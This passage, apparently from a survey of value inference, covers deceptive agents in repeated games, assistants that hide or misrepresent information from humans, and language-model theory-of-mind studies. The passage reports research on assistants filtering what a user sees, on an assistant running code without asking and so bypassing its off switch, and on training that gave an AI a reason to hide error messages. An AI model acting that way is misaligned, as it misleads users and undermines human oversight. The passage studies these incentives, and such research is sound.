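Suppose the row player knows that table 1 applies. A naive row player expects the column player to choose each column equally often, so it plays top, which yields 2 on average, compared with 0.67 for bottom. The column player recognises the pattern and plays middle, so both get 0. A deceptive row player starts with bottom, as if table 2 applied, and the column player responds with left and loses 4. But a column player who reasons one level deeper recognises the bluff and plays right, so the row player loses 2. The row player attributes this move to random error because none of its models of the column player predicts it as a deliberate choice.

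### Detecting a mismatch without explaining it

Alon and colleagues add a mechanism that monitors whether the partner's behaviour fits any type the agent knows. For each type, it simulates 200 possible histories and compares the real one with them in two ways:

- It compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress well, so twelve offers of 0.1 stand out from random ones.
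- It compares the agent's total reward with the simulated totals. Accepting everything from a random sender brings 6 on average over 12 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. A total of 1.2 is more than four standard deviations too low.

If a type fails either test, the mechanism rules it out for the rest of the game. Once no types remain, the agent stops acting on its beliefs about the partner. In the ultimatum game, it refuses all further offers, so both players get nothing. In the zero-sum game, it picks the row with the best worst case. In table 1, this is the top row. The other player's best reply is the middle column, which gives both players 0.

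The receiver still does not know whom it faces or what they want. However, a sender that reasons more deeply can simulate the receiver, including its mechanism, so the threat of refusal affects the sender before the receiver carries it out. In the simulations, the sender still posed as random but had to vary its offers and let the receiver earn more. The ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

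A more equal split did not always leave the receiver better off. The exploited receiver's benchmark reward was 0.1 per round. Against the sender who insisted on keeping only 0.1, the best settings doubled that reward, but some more than halved it. The sender who insisted on 0.5 usually triggered the mechanism early, and the receiver then earned less than 0.1 under all but the most lenient settings.

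The mechanism also punishes innocent partners. With limits at the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated rewards, a truly random sender has about a 20% chance of failing the reward test in each round, and a single failure is permanent. The probability of a false alarm was below one half at the most lenient settings and nearly 1 at strict ones. Even with lenient settings, the receiver's average reward from a random sender fell from 0.5 to about 0.4 per round.

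Alon and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism would not detect a perfect imitator, although a sender who perfectly imitated a random sender would have to pay as much as one. The mechanism also cannot distinguish deception from an ordinary modelling error, and it may react to a partner who is more generous than expected.

### When suspicion is misplaced

Giving the receiver a deeper model creates new problems. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) tested a receiver that expects senders to pretend to act randomly. The receiver recognised the deceptive sender and responded deceptively, refusing low offers to seem more demanding than it was.

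But this receiver needed about five rounds to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for the simpler receiver. It did even worse with the simple senders who start near zero. Their offers did not fit its model of a deceiver, so it took them for random senders and accepted the offers. These senders improve their offers only after a refusal, so the receiver never saw the evidence that would have corrected its mistake. A pragmatic robot can make a similar mistake with someone who is not teaching. Alon and colleagues suggest that this kind of over-interpretation could contribute to paranoia, but they simulated agents and did not test people.

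### An assistant that hides information

An assistant can also influence a person by changing what the person sees. In a partially observable assistance game, a human and an assistant share the human's reward, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but each may see things that the other cannot. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) examined whether such an assistant could have a reason to hide information from the human.

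An action *interferes* with the human's observations if some other action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give her a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the true state could produce the second from the first, for example by deleting lines from a list, but not the first from the second.

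In one example, a human asks an assistant for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package, and installs one. Only the assistant knows which versions work with her other software, and it can influence her only by removing entries from the list. If five versions are available and two work, she succeeds 40% of the time with the full list, and always succeeds if the assistant removes the three that don't work.

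Each removal counts as interference, but if the human knows the assistant's rule for removing entries, she can learn from the short list which versions work, which she couldn't learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies avoids interference if it is judged by the assistant's whole policy rather than by single actions. The assistant also doesn't need to take interfering actions if it has no private information or can freely send messages to the human.

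An assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. Suppose she has to choose between two computers, both optimised for ordinary processors. The assistant will later choose computers for her, and needs to know whether she prefers ones optimised for graphics processors. It can make one of the two look as if it were optimised for graphics processors and see which she picks. This makes sense only if she simply picks what looks best and cannot state her preference. The assistant is misrepresenting her options, which counts as interference even at the level of the whole policy.

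The assistant may also withhold details to prevent errors. In a third example, the human chooses between two options for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual page gives the exact values, while a summary shows only which option is better. If she is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, she earns 3.86 on average with the full page and 3.93 with the summary. She does worse with the full page because she chooses wrongly 27% of the time when it shows that the better option is worth only 1. But if $\beta$ is 0.5, she earns 3.71 with the full page and 3.52 with the summary. An assistant that overestimates her rationality could therefore hide information that would have helped her.

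Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which the assistant could hide some of five products before the human picked one. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products lowered the reward, but hiding became more worthwhile as the assistant knew more. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, which amounted to choosing for her, even though it knew less than she did.

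An assistant with different aims could hide the same information to mislead her. Emmons and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on human feedback gave an AI a reason to hide error messages. In an assistance game, the assistant can instead have an incentive to reveal them. In their example, an installation works half the time, and running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 if it worked and −2 if it failed. Without error messages, the human does best not to run the experiment and gets 0. If the assistant turns the messages on, she runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average.

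A shortened list alone does not show why the assistant shortened it. But if the assistant could easily have explained what it left out, the need to communicate does not justify the omission. This test is not conclusive, since explanations take time to read and people may misunderstand them. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs. Interference makes her less certain, but not systematically wrong. A person who does not know that a filter exists could be systematically wrong.

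Private information can also make a well-meaning assistant bypass its off switch. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), only the human knows whether her computer runs an old or a new system, and only the assistant knows which system its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, while new code is worth −5 on the old system and 5 on the new one. If the assistant always asks first, the human lets it proceed only on the new system, and the average value is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer to her less.

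### What strategic behaviour still reveals

An observer can still learn from the actions of an agent that misleads it if it knows how the agent misleads, as the sceptical seller learns from a walk to the further fruit. The observer has to know the agent's policy, or at least have a well-calibrated prior over the possible policies. To infer values, it therefore has to be right about what the agent gains from misleading it and how deeply the agent reasons. The ℵ-mechanism requires less, because it only tests the types the observer already knows, but it reveals nothing about what an unknown partner wants.

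Agents lose something by misleading the observer, which also limits how much they can hide. In the pricing example, the buyer who values the product at 100 gains from refusing the first offer only if their discount factor is above 0.5. A second false refusal is worthwhile only above 0.75, and a third only above 0.875. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) explains that this limit on the number of lies lets a seller learn what to charge a buyer who discounts the future at a constant rate. The seller's average loss per round, compared with a seller who already knew what to charge, then shrinks towards zero.

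*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) proves that no pricing method can achieve this if the buyer does not discount the future. If the seller sets prices at random, regardless of what the buyer does, even this buyer has no reason to lie, so the buyer's answers reveal the true value. But the buyer has a reason to lie again if the seller uses those answers to set prices.

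## Language models inferring other agents' values

Most of the observers described so far have a list of possible reward functions, types or strategies, and a formula for updating their probabilities. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. It has no such list or formula, but people now rely on language models to infer a user's wants from a conversation, or an agent's goals from a record of its actions.

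Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers for every word it processes. These numbers depend only on the model's fixed weights and the text so far, so they are a function of the history, as a belief state is. An unprocessed transcript is also a function of the history, so the numbers amount to a belief state about someone's values only if they encode how probable the different possibilities are and the model's replies depend on this encoding. A language model has less need for a compact belief than a robot navigating an office building, because it has access to the whole conversation each time it produces a word.

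A language model's behaviour provides some evidence of whether it forms beliefs about another agent's values. If its choices follow from a Bayesian posterior, the order of equivalent pieces of evidence should not matter, and the model should make most of its mistakes when two options are almost equally good. But a rule of thumb could produce the same choices. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple formula that estimates the belief from the model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, though the model may not use it. Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the activity so that it encodes a different belief, then checking whether the model's replies change as that belief implies.

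### Looking for a belief about a traveller

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues used all of these methods on one task in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (October 2026). In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A flight's value to the user is the sum of these features, each multiplied by a hidden weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The user always chooses the flight with the highest value, so each choice rules out all the weights that would have made another flight better. An ideal Bayesian assistant keeps a distribution over the weights and recommends the flight with the highest expected value.

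The researchers compared three versions of Gemma-2 9B, a small open model from 2024. The first had no extra training and agreed with the ideal assistant about a third of the time, which is no better than chance. The second was trained on the flights that users preferred, and the third on the ideal assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones.

| Test | Trained on users' choices | Trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations |
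|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ideal assistant | 69% | 84% |
| Error in the belief read by probes after four rounds (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Correct response to an implanted belief (chance is about 50%) | 52% | 77% |
| Agreement when the ideal assistant's formula uses the probed belief | 78% | 86% |

Imitating the ideal assistant's guesses worked better than learning the right answers. This is probably because the right answer often depends on preferences the user has not yet revealed, while the ideal assistant's guess depends only on the evidence so far.

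Changing the order of the rounds did not significantly affect either trained version. When the version trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to that assistant's second choice and 17% to its last choice.

Probes could read the belief from the middle layers of both trained versions, but not from the untrained one. To test whether the models used it, the researchers blended in activity typical of a particular preference, such as a liking for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and not otherwise. Only the version trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations did much better than chance, and a random change of the same size had almost no effect. Probes could still read the belief in the upper layers, but changing it there no longer affected the recommendation.

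The last row of the table shows how well each version used the belief it had encoded. The version trained on users' choices would have agreed with the ideal assistant nine percentage points more often if it had applied the right formula to its own probed belief. The other version would have gained only two points, so most of its remaining errors came from the belief itself.

The belief was also spread out, so changing the activity at one word in one layer had no effect, and the researchers had to change 33 positions across eight layers. They also restricted how information could flow through the version trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations. Its agreement fell from 84% to 68% when it could only gather the evidence from all rounds at once, and to 56% when it could only pass a running belief from one round to the next. It therefore seems to work more by rereading the evidence than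 by updating a stored belief, although both restrictions reduced agreement. Two other small models showed a similar overall pattern, but all the results come from a task in which the user's values have only four known dimensions.

### Revising an estimate over many turns

In June 2026, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (*BayesBench*) tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters and no special training. In the simplest task, the model sees up to 100 flips of a coin and predicts the next one. If every bias is equally likely at first, the correct probability of heads after $n$ heads in $t$ flips is $(1+n)/(2+t)$, so six heads in eight flips give 0.7. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5 and those of larger models often moved too close to 0 or 1.

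In another task, the researchers gave the model 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, and the model predicted the user's rating of another film. They hid the titles so that the model could not use information about the films from its training. Larger models identified the user's type more accurately, but this did not reliably lead to accurate predictions.

Taking part in a conversation could also bias a model's judgement. Some models read accounts of social conflicts from an online forum and predicted whether the forum would blame the person who wrote the post. When they replied to that person as they read, they favoured the person more than when they only read the same evidence. A model's sympathetic replies become part of its history and may influence its later judgement, even though they contain no new facts about the conflict.

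### Beliefs and goals are separate tests

Many theory of mind tests for language models measure whether a model can infer where a character thinks an object is. A model can do well on these and still be poor at inferring what the character wants. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) reports separate belief and goal scores for MMToM-QA, a set of 600 questions about people doing things around the house. Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning step by step, answered 93.3% of the belief questions correctly but only 51.5% of the goal questions. GPT-4o scored 85.3% and 43.5%.

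Yi and colleagues had the language model translate each story into a starting situation and a list of actions. An ordinary program then went through the list, carrying out each action that was possible when it came up, and the model answered questions from the resulting record. This raised Sonnet's score on questions about goals to 89.0% and GPT-4o's to 85.7%, while Sonnet's score on questions about beliefs barely changed. Yi and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks mainly test parsing and tracking. However, the record also lists what each person has seen and heard, so the program did some of the reasoning about minds.

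Some errors remained even when the record was correct. In one story, Karen opens a microwave, sees chips inside and leaves them there. The model concluded that she was looking for chips. By Bayes' rule, leaving them is evidence against this, because someone who wanted chips would probably have taken them. Of 40 wrong answers the researchers inspected, 27 came from faulty reasoning about a correct record.

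*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a different weakness in questions about nested beliefs. Suppose Amy and Ben watch someone put a cake in the fridge. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" has two layers, but a single event settles both. If Ben then leaves and Amy moves the cake to a cupboard, her own belief depends on the move, while her belief about Ben's depends on where they both saw the cake put. You, Wang and colleagues count the separate events that settle a question's layers. In Hi-ToM, an earlier benchmark, only 2.5% of the questions with four layers needed four separate events.

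They wrote 1,000 new questions in which every layer depends on a different event. Answering directly, GPT-6 Sol got 92.0% right with one layer and 32.5% with four, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 69.5% to 16.0%. On questions with four layers, extended reasoning raised the average of the four models tested from 20.0% to 60.5%. The average was 83.2% when the models instead wrote down who had witnessed what and a program looked up the answer. In a small pilot, people got 6.7% of such questions right, though they could not reread the stories.

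You and colleagues also looked inside two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. With four layers, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a question with fewer layers. When the researchers hid individual paragraphs from the models, these wrong answers usually depended most on the paragraph that settled the simpler question, so the models were using evidence from the story but applying it to the wrong person's view.

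These questions are about where objects are, not what anyone wants. The skill still matters for inferring values when people act on their beliefs about each other, as Bob did when he closed a door to help or hinder Alice.

### Answering and acting

A model may also give the right answer about another agent and then fail to act on it. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with teams of language-model agents in a simulated house. Each agent can enter only some rooms, knows things its partners do not, and can send only a few messages. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information, so that failures would not come simply from trouble moving around the house. After each run, they asked the agents what their partners knew.

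On the harder tasks, seven models answered 45.0% of these questions correctly on average but completed about 5% of the tasks. No model completed any of the harder tasks in all three attempts. In one failure, an agent knew which cabinet to use but told its partners only after they had put the object in the wrong one. In tasks where agents also had private aims, some agents announced them so early that their partners could block those aims.

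The size of this gap depends on how the researchers chose the tasks. They generated the harder ones mostly from examples that current models had failed to complete, which favours tasks where acting is difficult. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Pro completed 39.2% but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly, and Gemini-Flash also did better at acting than at answering. A score on questions is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will act, since it can be either higher or lower than the agent's score on tasks.

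### Combining a language model with Bayes' rule

In Bayesian theory of mind, researchers usually write the rules for the probability of each action by hand. A language model can supply these probabilities instead. Shi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MuMA-ToM*, found that language models were better at predicting what someone with a given goal would do than at inferring the goal from the behaviour. Their method, called LIMP, uses this strength:

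1. Language models turn a video and a text into a list of what two people did and said.
2. For each possible answer to a question, a language model writes a hypothesis about one person. It covers what the person believes about the world, whether they want to help or hinder the other person, and what they think the other person wants.
3. A language model estimates how likely each action and remark would be under each hypothesis.
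4. The program multiplies these probabilities together and picks the hypothesis with the highest result.

Suppose someone puts a potato in the fridge and then tells a person looking for one that it is there. The language model assigns this remark a low probability if the speaker wants to hinder, so the remark counts as strong evidence of helping. With models from 2024, LIMP answered 76.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o alone and 93.5% for people. Without the Bayesian step, LIMP scored 55.3%. LIMP follows the I-POMDP framework, but instead of calculating what one person thinks the other believes, it gives the language model the earlier actions and remarks and leaves that inference to the model.

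AutoToM (2025) repeatedly revises its model of the agent instead of using the same variables for every question. Yi and colleagues report that it scored 81.4% on the MuMA-ToM questions and 83.0% on MMToM-QA. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) describes a bargaining system that similarly divides the work between a language model and a separate module. The language model scores six possible orders of the opponent's priorities, and the module turns the scores into a posterior, which the system uses to choose offers. The paper does not treat these scores as calibrated probabilities, so the posterior's percentages may be wrong, but people can still inspect it to see what the system has inferred.

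A language model can also write the whole Bayesian model as a program. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (September 2026) demonstrated this in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* with memo, a programming language with built-in terms such as "knows", "thinks" and "chooses". In their example, Travis lives in San Diego and wants to visit Rachel, who studies at a University of California campus. He looks up which campus and buys a plane ticket. The question is whether he thinks she studies at Irvine.

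The language model, DeepSeek v4, listed nine campuses and three ways to travel, and estimated how good each way would be for reaching each campus. It then wrote a memo program in which every campus is equally likely, Travis knows the right one, and he chooses how to travel according to the Boltzmann formula. The memo program, not the language model, performs the Bayesian update. With $\beta = 1$, the results for five of the nine campuses are as follows.

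| Campus | Value of driving, train, flying | Probability that he flies | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 1, 0, 5 | 0.98 | 11% | 27% |
| Davis | 1, 0, 4 | 0.94 | 11% | 26% |
| Santa Barbara | 3, 1, 2 | 0.24 | 11% | 7% |
| Irvine | 4, 2, −2 | 0.002 | 11% | 0.06% |
| San Diego | 5, 2, −5 | 0.00004 | 11% | 0.001% |

Travis almost certainly does not think Rachel is at Irvine, because otherwise he would have driven there. The exact probability depends heavily on the language model's guesses and on $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.2, the probability of Irvine is 5.6%, almost a hundred times higher. The Bayesian step makes these assumptions visible, but they may still be wrong.

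Memo also rules out some programming mistakes. Suppose Zoe wants to meet Ali but does not know which bar he is in. In an ordinary probabilistic language, a careless program can let her choose his bar anyway, and so predict that they will almost certainly meet. Memo rejects such a program because Zoe would be acting on something she doesn't know. Chandra and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and report no accuracy score.

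### Giving a network separate outputs for beliefs and preferences

Researchers can also train a network to output an agent's beliefs and preferences separately, instead of adding a Bayesian program. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, November 2026) does this with small networks that take movements as input instead of text. Simulated walkers travel to 24 places, such as classrooms and restaurants. All the places are open, but a walker may wrongly believe that some are closed.

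The network receives ten earlier trips by the same walker, five recent trips and part of the current one. It infers the walker's preferences from the earlier trips. If the walker has stopped going to a favourite place, this suggests that they think it is closed. The last part of the network predicts the destination using only the inferred preferences and beliefs and the current route, so researchers can change a belief or preference and see how the prediction changes.

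Halfway through a trip, the network's top prediction of the walker's destination was right 36% of the time, compared with 35% for a Bayesian planner with a rough model of how walkers choose routes. By the end of the trip, the planner was right 93% of the time and the network 56%. When the researchers marked the destination as a place the walker believed was closed, the network correctly gave it a lower probability.

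The network did not infer walkers' beliefs reliably. It scored 0.33 at identifying the places that walkers thought were closed, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Removing the part that inferred beliefs changed the accuracy of its destination predictions by less than one percentage point. Training also relied on the simulator's record of each walker's true beliefs and preferences, which does not exist for real people.

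### Inferring a language model's own reward function

An observer can also apply inverse reinforcement learning to a language model, treating the prompt as the situation and the reply as the action. Developers often tune a model to earn a high reward $r$, based on human ratings, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the tuning succeeds completely, the probability of reply $y$ to prompt $x$ is

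$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. This is the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1/\tau$, except that it also weights each reply by how likely it was before tuning.

Suppose the original model gave each of two replies a probability of 20%, and the tuned model gives them 60% and 5%. The first is now 12 times as likely as the second, so its reward is higher by $\tau \ln 12$, or about $2.5\tau$. If the original probabilities had also been 60% and 5%, the two rewards would be equal. An observer that sees only the tuned model therefore cannot tell whether a reply is common because the tuning rewarded it or because it was common already.

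Even with both models, the observer cannot separate the size of the rewards from $\tau$ or compare rewards for replies to different prompts, because the usual ambiguities of IRL remain. Tuning may also stop well short of the best policy, in which case the inferred function mixes what developers rewarded with what the model failed to learn. The function describes the replies that tuning favoured on the prompts the observer tried.
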